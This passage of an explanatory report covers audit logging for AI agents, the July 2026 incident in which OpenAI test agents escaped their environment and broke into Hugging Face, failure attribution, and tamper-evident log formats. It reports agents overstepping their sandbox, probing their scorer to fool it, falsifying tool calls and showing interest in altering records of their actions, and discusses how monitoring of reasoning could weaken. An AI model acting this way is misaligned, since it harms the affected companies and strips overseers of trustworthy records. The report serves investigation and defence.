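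| How to match its records | trace and event identifiers | identifiers carried in the message | process number and time |

In the refund case, the agent's log contains a proposed call for £180. If the gateway's copy of the outgoing message reads "refund order 5512" with no amount, the fault lies in the retailer's code that turned the call into a message. If the copy includes the £180 limit, the payment company has to explain what happened to it. An investigator with only the agent's log would suspect the payment company in both cases.

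A gateway can read a message only if the traffic passes through it unencrypted. Recording in the operating system can avoid this limit. AgentSight, one of the surveyed systems, places probes at the encryption software's interface and in the operating system's kernel. It can monitor an agent's exchanges with its model and their effects on the machine without changes to the application. Such monitoring would help if the agent started a program that bypassed the gateway, but the record might show only that process 4127 opened a connection, with nothing to link it to the customer's request.

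Matching such records by time is unreliable on a busy system. If the retailer sends five refunds a second and the clocks may differ by up to a second either way, about ten refunds could match each timestamp. The order number or a fingerprint of the message would usually identify the right one. The call identifier c1 is better still, if the retailer's software passes it on to every program that works on the refund.

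Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about where to block a bad call. Software near the model may have access to information about which document prompted a request, but it can't stop requests that bypass it. A check at the receiving service can stop those too, but it may lack the information to show why the agent sent them. For payments, the retailer should log at least the call the model proposed and the message that left its own system.

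### What the companies can share

A retailer and its payment company can settle much of this in a contract. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls such an arrangement federated governance, in which several organizations run agents under agreed rules but none controls the whole system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for keeping audit trails coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. Here that is the retailer, but it can't make the payment company keep a field unless the contract requires it.

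The payment company needs the order or payment reference, the permitted amount, the expiry time and proof that the retailer approved the request. It doesn't need the customer's message, the retrieved policy or the staff member's name. It should send back the amount paid, the scope it received, the time and its own record's identifier. Each company can keep the rest in its own restricted store and release it only for a dispute.

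The audit context can itself give away information. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an outside company can use it to learn that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is and who took part. A payment company that received the full chain for every refund could work out how many staff the retailer has approving them and how often each one does. The draft offers several ways to limit this:

- **An opaque identifier** can replace the chain when a request leaves the retailer. Only the retailer can then look up the names, so an investigator depends on its cooperation.
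- **Different identifiers for each service** stop two outside companies from combining their records of the same customer. They also make it harder to join the records for a legitimate investigation.
- **Encryption** can make the identifier readable only to a chosen auditor. This works when the payment company has no need to match the records itself.
- **Fingerprints** can stand in for prompts and tool results, with the text held elsewhere.

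Amounts are as easy to guess from their fingerprints as phone numbers are, so the companies would have to mix in a secret value and later give it to the auditor.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that organizations share even less, exchanging only the public keys needed to check each other's certificates. For each action it allows, the receiving organization logs the requesting agent, the model, the time, the tool and a fingerprint of the arguments. An auditor who was given the original arguments could check them against the fingerprint and confirm that the refund call contained £240. But no field records the scope, so the auditor couldn't tell from this log that the limit was £180.

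In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that an action stayed within its permissions without revealing the people or limits involved. Surapani and colleagues consider this a subject for research, because a chain can have several issuers and a scope written in ordinary language, which is hard to turn into something a proof can check.

The companies also have to agree on how long to keep their records. If the payment company deletes its records after 90 days and the customer complains on day 120, the retailer has nothing left to look up there with the shared identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an option in which each agent sends its records to the other's store over the connection they already use. The retailer would then still have the payment company's account of the refund, but it would also hold more of another company's data. Each company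 runs its own agent's store in this arrangement, so an independent store would deserve more trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* goes further.

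## Reconstructing an agent's actions after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to work out what had happened without knowing whose agents they were, whereas the retailer in the refund example knew which company held the other half of the record. The evidence was in several places, and Hugging Face controlled only one of them.

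### The records that survived

Hugging Face's own logs covered its API and the machines that process datasets, so they could show what reached those systems but not what the agents did elsewhere. The agents ran much of that other activity from an outside code sandbox they had taken over. According to the company's summary, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary at length, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the full timeline.

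The security company HiddenLayer and OpenAI both held records that Hugging Face didn't. HiddenLayer had copied files that the agents left in two public repositories, as described in its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. It let three outside researchers read them for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

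| Where the records were | Content | Amount | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | platform logs | not stated | actions on other companies' machines |
| Outside sandbox | agents' logs | basis for about 17,600 actions | Hugging Face retrieved only some of them |
| HiddenLayer | tools, command output and stolen files | 547 objects listed, 510 retrieved | under 9 of about 108 hours |
| OpenAI | transcripts; messages between agents | about 1,300; over 70,000 | some activity; exact times of most actions |

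The object count is uncertain, because SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a longer version of HiddenLayer's account, gives 544.

The sandbox logs mattered most for the first two days, 9 and 10 July. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the production logs probably held little trace of what they did before then. The agents took 4,914 of the recovered actions, or 28%, on those two days, according to the daily totals in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

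Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many actions are missing. Hugging Face describes the 17,600 actions as those it was able to recover, and it deciphered most, but not all, of the agents' encoded data. According to noze, network flow logs rule out bulk extraction from one internal database. Flow logs record how much data moved between machines, so they're good evidence against a large transfer but not a small one.

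### Grouping the actions and matching them to the company's logs

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay page for the timeline, groups 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each, and divides the campaign into nine phases. Neither the replay page nor the summary gives the rule for forming a cluster. Clustering helps when an agent tries one command on 40 addresses, because a reader can take in the 40 resulting entries as one.

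The grouping rule affects which events end up in the same cluster. Grouping by similar wording would put a failed attempt on Thursday with a successful one on Saturday, while grouping by time would separate them. Investigators should therefore keep the original records and add the cluster number and the version of the rule to each one, so that others can regroup the events.

Hugging Face mapped the sandbox logs to shell commands and to the answers the agents submitted for their test, then compared the logs with those from its own platform. A sandbox entry shows what an agent tried to do, and a matching entry at Hugging Face shows that the attempt reached the platform. Intruders don't pass on a company's trace identifiers, so an investigator has to match entries by time, address and request content.

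The agents' encoding made secrets in the logs, such as passwords and keys, hard to find with a plain text search. According to noze, such a search found only 25% of the secrets that were found by reproducing the encoding. A company that replaced only the secrets from the first search would have left the other three-quarters in use. The log already contained the missed secrets, so the problem wasn't completeness in Nian and colleagues' sense.

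### Why models read the logs, and how well they did

Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline from the recovered log, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, this took hours instead of days. At one minute per action, one person would need about 37 eight-hour days to read the log.

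Hugging Face first tried commercial models over the internet. The providers' guardrails blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

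METR's team had the same problem at OpenAI, whose cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis until the company let the researchers use a model without them. A company that expects to investigate attacks should test its chosen model on old attack logs beforehand. It should also log every refusal during the investigation, because otherwise a batch of events that the model refused to read could look like one in which it found nothing.

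A model that doesn't refuse to read a log can still misread it. METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of model calls over six days, and describe their AI analysts as often unreliable. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one didn't state explicitly that an agent's misleadingly labeled code change was malicious.

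To check whether its records were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from those the agents had sent each other and looked for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The retailer could do the same by picking 100 refunds at random from its bank statement and looking for the trace of each one.

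### What the logs showed and what investigators inferred

Hugging Face's records showed that the agents had opened five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to cybersecurity tests. The company said it had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test.

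METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, reached a somewhat different view. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have helped them little. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. METR also estimated that about 700 agents took part, whereas Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout.

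METR's account of the aim is probably better, because it rests on what the agents wrote at the time. It is still an interpretation, and it relies partly on passages the AI analysts chose. The transcripts were also an imperfect record of actions, because about 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified. As far as METR could see, those falsified calls were in small tests.

The early evidence didn't even identify the operator. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

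An incident record should keep conclusions about an agent's motives separate from the events. The event log should record that the agent opened five datasets, while the conclusion that it wanted the answers belongs in a separate finding with an author, a date and the identifiers of the events that support it. Hugging Face could then revise the finding after reading METR's report without changing the log.

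### Finding the step that caused a failure

Hugging Face knew the outcome of the intrusion but needed to reconstruct the sequence of actions, which developers investigating an ordinary failure often have in full. Those developers need to find the cause, a task researchers call failure attribution. Several groups have measured how well models do it.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition of failure attribution. A failed run has steps 1 to n, and people mark the earliest step, e, whose error ultimately caused the failure. A model reads the run and predicts that step as ê. Step accuracy is the probability that ê = e. Agent accuracy is the probability that the same agent acted at ê and e. If the retailer's support agent acts at steps 2, 5 and 9 and makes its mistake at step 5, a prediction of step 9 counts as correct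 for agent accuracy but wrong for step accuracy.

In tests on the 2025 benchmark Who&When, models looked for the error in a run by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving the section suspected of containing the error. Even the strongest models rarely found the right step, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 170 failed runs. They looked for the first error from which the agent never recovered, which isn't always the first error it made. In one run taken from the Who&When benchmark, the agent had recovered from the error marked there and failed because of a later one.

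The AgentRx software writes rules that a correct run should follow and checks each step against them. For example, when an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx recounts the options from the tool's output. A judge model, GPT-5 in the main tests, then reads the run and the list of broken rules and picks the decisive step.

| Type of run | Runs | Median steps | Step accuracy, judge alone | Step accuracy, best AgentRx setting |
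|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Average accuracy, weighted by the number of runs, rises from 49% to 56%. Choosing the best setting for each type slightly overstates AgentRx's accuracy. The cloud-service runs also raise both averages, since a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. For the retail runs, which most resemble the refund agent's work, the answer was wrong more than half the time.

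GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would probably score higher. But METR used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on much longer transcripts and still found serious errors. An investigator can use a model's answer to decide where to start reading, but shouldn't treat it as a finding.

People are slower, and nobody has shown that they're always right. The annotators needed 62.5 hours for the 170 runs, or 22 minutes each. On 30 runs that three people labeled separately, their agreement averaged 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but all three read the same trace, so they could agree on the wrong cause if the trace lacks the real one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous.

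Early errors also affect later steps, which can then be mistaken for the cause of the failure. In one of the web tasks, an agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't and planned its work around the file. Much later, at step 51, a guardrail blocked something, and AgentRx attributed the failure to the guardrail.

Newer methods try to avoid this by tracing which earlier steps each step relied on. *FALAT* (Rafi, 2026) separates steps that introduce an error from those that inherit it. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count, which is wrong. DeFA places the fault at step 16. Its judge checks whether the agent could have acted correctly at that step and whether doing so would have made the run succeed.

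In a trace as flat as the earlier refund tree, the parent links don't record these dependencies. If the log listed which earlier results went into each model call, the investigator, or the model, wouldn't have to guess them.

### What a missing field would hide

Barke and colleagues measured how much the judge's answers improve with extra evidence, such as the list of broken rules. They didn't remove fields from the log to see how much accuracy falls. But their breakdown of causes gives a rough idea of which fields matter, because some causes are impossible to recognize without a particular piece of text.

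In about 52 of the 170 runs, the decisive error was misreading a tool's output, which an investigator can't detect without the output. In about 41 runs the agent departed from its instructions or plan, and in about 21 the user hadn't given it enough information. Recognizing those errors requires the instructions and the user's messages. These three causes account for two-thirds of the failures, and OpenTelemetry's default settings omit the text needed to identify them. The defaults would be more useful for the roughly eight runs in which a connection or service failed.

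To test this directly, someone could delete the tool outputs from all 170 runs and run the judge again to see how much its accuracy changes, then do the same for the system prompt, the tool arguments and other fields. AgentRx's cheaper mode costs $0.18 per run, so testing each field would cost about $31. The runs come mostly from benchmarks, so a company should repeat the test on its own failures before deciding which fields to drop.

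### Whether to log the model's reasoning

METR and Hugging Face gave different accounts of the agents' aim, largely because only METR could read the agents' written reasoning. This supports Ezell and colleagues' view that investigators should have access to such reasoning. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) goes further and includes it in its schema, while *Agent Flight Recorder*, a proposed format for agents' records, leaves it out.

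AgentTrace sorts events into three categories. Operational events cover the agent's own function calls, contextual events cover its use of outside systems such as databases, and cognitive events cover prompts, completions, extracted reasoning and estimates of confidence. When AgentTrace finds a marked reasoning passage in a completion, it removes the passage from the answer and logs it as a cognitive event. Otherwise, it leaves the completion unchanged.

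The third category is too broad for an audit because it combines prompts and completions, which are direct evidence, with the model's own account of what it was doing. A company that wanted to delete reasoning after a week and keep prompts for a year would have to split the category first. AgentTrace also logs summaries of function arguments, which could omit the £180 in a refund. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the software's overhead as low but report no measurements of it. They also report no test of whether the reasoning helps anyone find a cause.

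One objection to logging a model's reasoning is privacy. The reasoning may include a customer's medical details, or guesses about them that may be false. The stronger objection, which Ezell and colleagues concede, is that stated reasoning can differ from how the model reached its answer.

The reasoning an agent records as it works is probably still better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their behavior after tests in which they had cheated. Even those that acknowledged the action often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote at the time that the attack was outside their task. They showed strong interest in altering the record of their actions but not their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have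 read both.

Agents' written reasoning may not remain this revealing. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes the ability to monitor reasoning as fragile and advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". A model trained that way might keep breaking rules but stop writing down its reasons.

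*Loss of Oversight*, a May report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), calls written reasoning the most informative signal for monitoring a model, but one under significant pressure. In December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore useful to an investigator mainly for what it contains. If an agent writes "this is out of scope" and then goes ahead, the investigator has a strong lead. The absence of such a remark is weak evidence that the agent saw no problem, and it gets weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

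For agents that can spend money or change data, reasoning seems worth keeping in the same restricted store as the prompts, in its own field. It should be labelled as the original text, a summary or an encrypted copy. METR's report marks paraphrased reasoning with curly brackets, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages word for word. The number of reasoning tokens belongs in the ordinary log. If the text is missing but the count is 4,000, the model wrote reasoning that somebody withheld or deleted. A count of zero means there was no reasoning to keep, so the investigator has to rely on the inputs, the tool calls and their results.

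## Record formats that reveal later alteration

After the overpaid refund, the retailer's log shows a £180 limit and the payment company's log shows none. Both logs are ordinary databases, so either company could have edited its own after the customer complained without readers noticing. People can therefore rely on an ordinary log only if they trust its keeper and everyone else who can write to it. The agent may also have write access, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were interested in altering the record of their actions.

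### A hash chain on three refund events

A hash chain makes later edits to a log visible. Each record contains a fingerprint (a hash) of the record before it, so if someone changes even one character of a record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

Suppose the retailer logs three events from the refund. The approval record comes first, so it contains no earlier fingerprint. The software computes the approval record's fingerprint, `3b1e`, and writes it into the payment record. It then fingerprints the whole payment record, including `3b1e`, and writes the result into the third record.

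| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval: order 5512, up to £180 | none | `3b1e` |
| 2 | payment: order 5512, £240 | `3b1e` | `77d0` |
| 3 | reply: "refund complete" | `77d0` | `e5a2` |

These four-character values are made up. SHA-256, the usual function, gives 64 characters.

Suppose someone at the retailer now changes £180 to £240 in record 1 to hide the overpayment. The record's fingerprint becomes `c904`, but record 2 still contains the old one, `3b1e`. Anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

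The same person could repair the link by writing `c904` into record 2. That changes record 2's fingerprint and breaks the link to record 3, so record 3 needs the same repair. The chain is then consistent again, but all three records have new fingerprints, and the last one has changed from `e5a2` to `90dd`. A computer can redo a million links within minutes, so a chain that only the retailer holds is weak evidence to an outsider. It is much better evidence if someone else received `e5a2` on the day of the refund.

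### Merkle trees and outside copies

An outsider who holds only `e5a2` needs every record in the chain to check any one of them. In a dispute over one refund, the retailer would have to hand over other customers' records too.

A Merkle tree lets a retailer prove to an auditor that one record was in the log without showing the others. With four records, A to D, the software fingerprints each one, then joins the fingerprints of A and B and fingerprints the result. It does the same for C and D, then joins the two results and fingerprints them to get the root, which changes if any record changes. To prove that C was in the log, the retailer hands over C, the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the published root.

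For 100 records, the proof needs at most seven fingerprints, or 224 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof takes only 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, already uses Merkle trees on a very large scale.

A dishonest company could still keep two versions of its log and show one root to its business partner and another to its auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agents' runs, guards against this by having a group of independent witnesses together sign each root before anyone accepts it.

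### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain, a tree and outside publication in a format for agents. Each event has eight fields:

| Field | In the refund |
|---|---|
| Intent | the call the model proposed, with its arguments |
| Policy evaluation | the rules that checked it, their version and verdicts |
| Human approval | the approver, the time and the text on the approval screen |
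| Execution | the exact call that the software sent to the refund tool |
| Effects | the payment reference, or an error |
| Context provenance | the policy document and earlier results used, with fingerprints; test or production system |
| Code provenance | fingerprints of the agent, its tools and its add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | the agent that passed on the task, a link to its log, and the scope it granted |

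An investigator could compare the proposed £180 with the executed £240 in one record. But if the software writes that record only after the effects are known, a crash just after the payment would lose the record of the approval as well.

The chain holds only a small record of each event, with its number, time, tool name and a fingerprint of the full content. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere, with a separate key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only the keys for those three.

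Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. They generated artificial runs of up to 10,000 tool calls, then tampered with a 10,000-call log at ten positions for each kind of attack. In a fork, the attacker writes a second version of the log from some point onward.

| Configuration | Layer added | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
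|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | plain JSON text | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | the eight fields, in a compact binary format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle | a tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | roots published on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. But the plain log already takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the actual increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either delay is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software had to prepare the root for publication.

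The chain caught 90% of the edits because one of the ten positions tested was the last record, which has no later record to check it against. A random edit to a 10,000-event log would hit the last record only once in 10,000 times, so a chain would miss far fewer than one edit in ten. However, someone who has just made a wrong payment has a strong reason to edit the last record.

The tree reveals that edit because the record no longer matches the fingerprints saved when the batch closed. An intruder who controls the whole machine could tamper with those fingerprints too. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that detecting entries removed from the end of the log then requires a copy on another machine, and that nobody can trust entries written after the break-in.

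**Publishing the roots** is cheap if the company doesn't do it too often, because the fee depends on the number of roots, not the number of events. The full system uses a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the paper's projected cost is $6,885 on Ethereum itself or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A retailer that published one root an hour would pay about six cents a day on the cheaper network, but an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of unpublished records.

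Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and say a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that agree on one in advance. The retailer and the payment company already have a contract, so they could send each other their roots every hour. However, if the retailer loses its stored content, the root shows only that a log once existed.

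The search tests used three invented incidents. In one, the investigator had to find a guardrail's decision on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 records, only one of them correct, for a precision of 0.013. A search on the field for the guardrail's rule returned only the correct record, for a precision of 1.0. For a question about delegation, the text search returned 13 records, one of them correct (0.077), and the field search again had a precision of 1.0.

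This improvement comes from the named fields, not the chain, because the configuration with the schema alone also scored 1.0. OpenTelemetry spans also have named fields, so a company that already logs its guardrail decisions that way might gain much less. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they planted the failures and chose the queries themselves, and that their baseline was plain text instead of a mature audit system. Their only real data was 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, which they used to check the time per event.

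### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for agents, also built on a hash chain. The August 2026 version requires twelve fields in every record:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Record and time | `record_id`, `timestamp` |
| Agent and run | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `session_id` |
| Event | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` |
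| How thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity | `trust_level` |
| Place in the chain | `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` |
| Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action | `record_phase` |

The last field is new in this version. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, an agent that moves money must have a record of the authorization before the payment and, according to the draft, should have another afterward. If the system crashed during the refund, the first record would still exist. However, the software that writes the record also fills in its phase, so it could label a late record `pre_execution`. An optional timestamp from an outside service makes such false labeling harder to hide.

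Unlike the Flight Recorder, the format requires fingerprints in the log instead of raw inputs and outputs, which it forbids. In the draft's worked example, an agent transfers £500. The payment record holds a fingerprint of the tool's parameters but neither the amount nor the recipient. The £500 appears only in the preceding decision record, in an optional field for the action's estimated cost. An investigator can't identify the recipient unless somebody kept a copy of the request.

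The format also has seven action types, none of which is approval by a person. An optional field covers a person who intervenes in or overrides an action, but it's unclear whether this includes a staff member who only approves a refund.

The IETF lists Sharif's draft as an individual submission, and no working group has adopted it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this version expires in February 2027. A company could borrow its ideas but shouldn't expect other companies' software to read the format.

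*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft whose February version expired in August, takes the opposite approach to content. It has fields for the messages, the tools' inputs and outputs, and any available reasoning. This gives an investigator far more to read but also leaves far more personal data to protect. The software signs the record as a whole, either at the end of the conversation or at set checkpoints, and nobody can detect a change made before signing. Birkholz and colleagues also state that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true.

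### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain protects records after the software writes them, but the software may have omitted something or written something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the software of the coding agent aider so that it omitted a model reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

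Software also leaves events out of records without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three at once, the software refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. This or a similar refusal happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the resulting records looked complete.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that chaining and signing records cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose an agent makes an unapproved payment and doesn't log it. The log, the signatures and any root held by an outsider are the same as if the payment had never happened, so no check that uses only these can detect the payment.

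Reading a log more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models whether someone had changed the record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

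The researchers detected alterations far better with a second log, kept outside the agents' software and beyond the agents' control. They checked each log for events missing from the other. On records from runs with a model they hadn't used before, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

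The second log has to identify the agent as well as the action. In an example from Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't tell which unless the gateway also records what program sent each email.

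For refunds, the payment company is the obvious second writer. Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for what it received. The service would encrypt the receipt so only the agent's owner could read it, then publish it in a public log with outside witnesses. The retailer couldn't forge or quietly delete a receipt for the £240 refund. Figuera concedes that services could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that they currently have no reason to issue receipts.

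Numbering events, as Claude Code does, helps reveal some gaps. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, has outside recorders number the events on each channel, but an event that bypasses the recorder gets no number. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that can include the number of records, which would reveal a missing ending. If the closing record is missing too, the session looks the same as one that crashed, so the company should investigate crashes that follow a payment.

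### Fingerprints that someone can guess

Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a content fingerprint to recover the original data is true in practice for a long document, but not for short values such as phone numbers. At a billion fingerprints a second, an attacker can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds.

Amounts are even easier to guess, because there are only 100,000 possible refunds below £1,000, counted in pence. A fingerprint of a refund call also covers the order number, but an attacker who knows that number only has to guess the amount.

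A keyed fingerprint, which mixes in a secret value, prevents such guesses. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in 2026. The guidelines describe plain fingerprints as generally insufficient to keep personal data confidential on a public blockchain. They recommend keyed ones, but still count those as personal data.

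An auditor needs the key to check a fingerprint, so if the retailer used one key for its whole log, an auditor checking one refund could also test guesses about all the others. A separate random key for each record prevents this and takes only 32 bytes. The keys should be in the restricted store with the text, because anyone who obtains both the log and the keys can test guesses about the text.

### Deleting text from a permanent log

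Customers can have a legal right to have their data deleted, but a lawful deletion breaks a hash chain just as a dishonest one does. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a marker that contains the record's hash. The replacement still breaks the link to the next record, but the hash lets checking software accept the break.

Someone could remove an embarrassing record and call it a privacy deletion. The deletion marker has fields for the reason and the time, but not for the person who authorized the deletion. A company that uses these markers should log each deletion as a separate event that names the approver.

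Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest destroying the key to the encrypted content instead. The chain holds only a fingerprint of that content, so it stays intact. But their software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so it can recompute an event's key after that key is destroyed. They therefore say the company has to destroy or replace the batch key. By their formula, the batch key can be recomputed from a master secret, so the company would have to get rid of that too. Giving each customer a separate random key would be simpler. The company could then destroy one key, including any backup copies, and leave everyone else's records readable.

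Even then, the chain contains a plain fingerprint of the original content. A record with eight full fields is much harder to guess than a phone number, but someone who knew everything except the amount could test possible amounts against the fingerprint. Adding a random value to the content before fingerprinting it would prevent this, as long as the company destroyed that value along with the key.

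The law is unsettled on whether destroying a key counts as deletion. The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data. It says that deleting the key makes the data unintelligible only if the key hasn't already leaked, and only until someone breaks the encryption. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even in encrypted or fingerprinted form. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the guidelines don't explain when encryption or fingerprinting makes data effectively anonymous. They also apply only in part to a chain that a single company runs for itself, as the retailer would. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the law.

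The retailer can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping personal text out of the chain. The chain would hold a keyed fingerprint of the text, and the restricted store would hold the text and its key until the retailer deletes both. The times, tool names and record numbers left in the chain could still identify a customer, so they need a deletion date too. Deleting them is easier if each session has its own chain, as in Sharif's draft, because the retailer can then remove an old session without breaking the links in any other.

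## What the EU AI Act and the logging standards require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes logging compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't one of them. Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and prioritizing emergency calls. A second group is AI that manufacturers build into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

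Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does. If the retailer let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would be assessing creditworthiness, and the logging duties would apply to that work. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", which is too broad, since few coding or refund agents do anything on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The article is more convincing on the exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision. An agent that calls tools and acts on the results would struggle to qualify for it.

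The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the change was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. Guides from before July, including Help Net Security's, still give the old date.

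### The duties in four articles

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so notes that staff write up afterwards aren't enough. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes that the events must serve:

| Purpose | Example from an agent that approves instalment plans |
|---|---|
| Identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification of it | refusals of older customers double after a change to the system prompt |
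| Help the provider monitor the system after release | each decision, with the versions that produced it |
| Help the deployer monitor the system in use | a staff member overrides a refusal |

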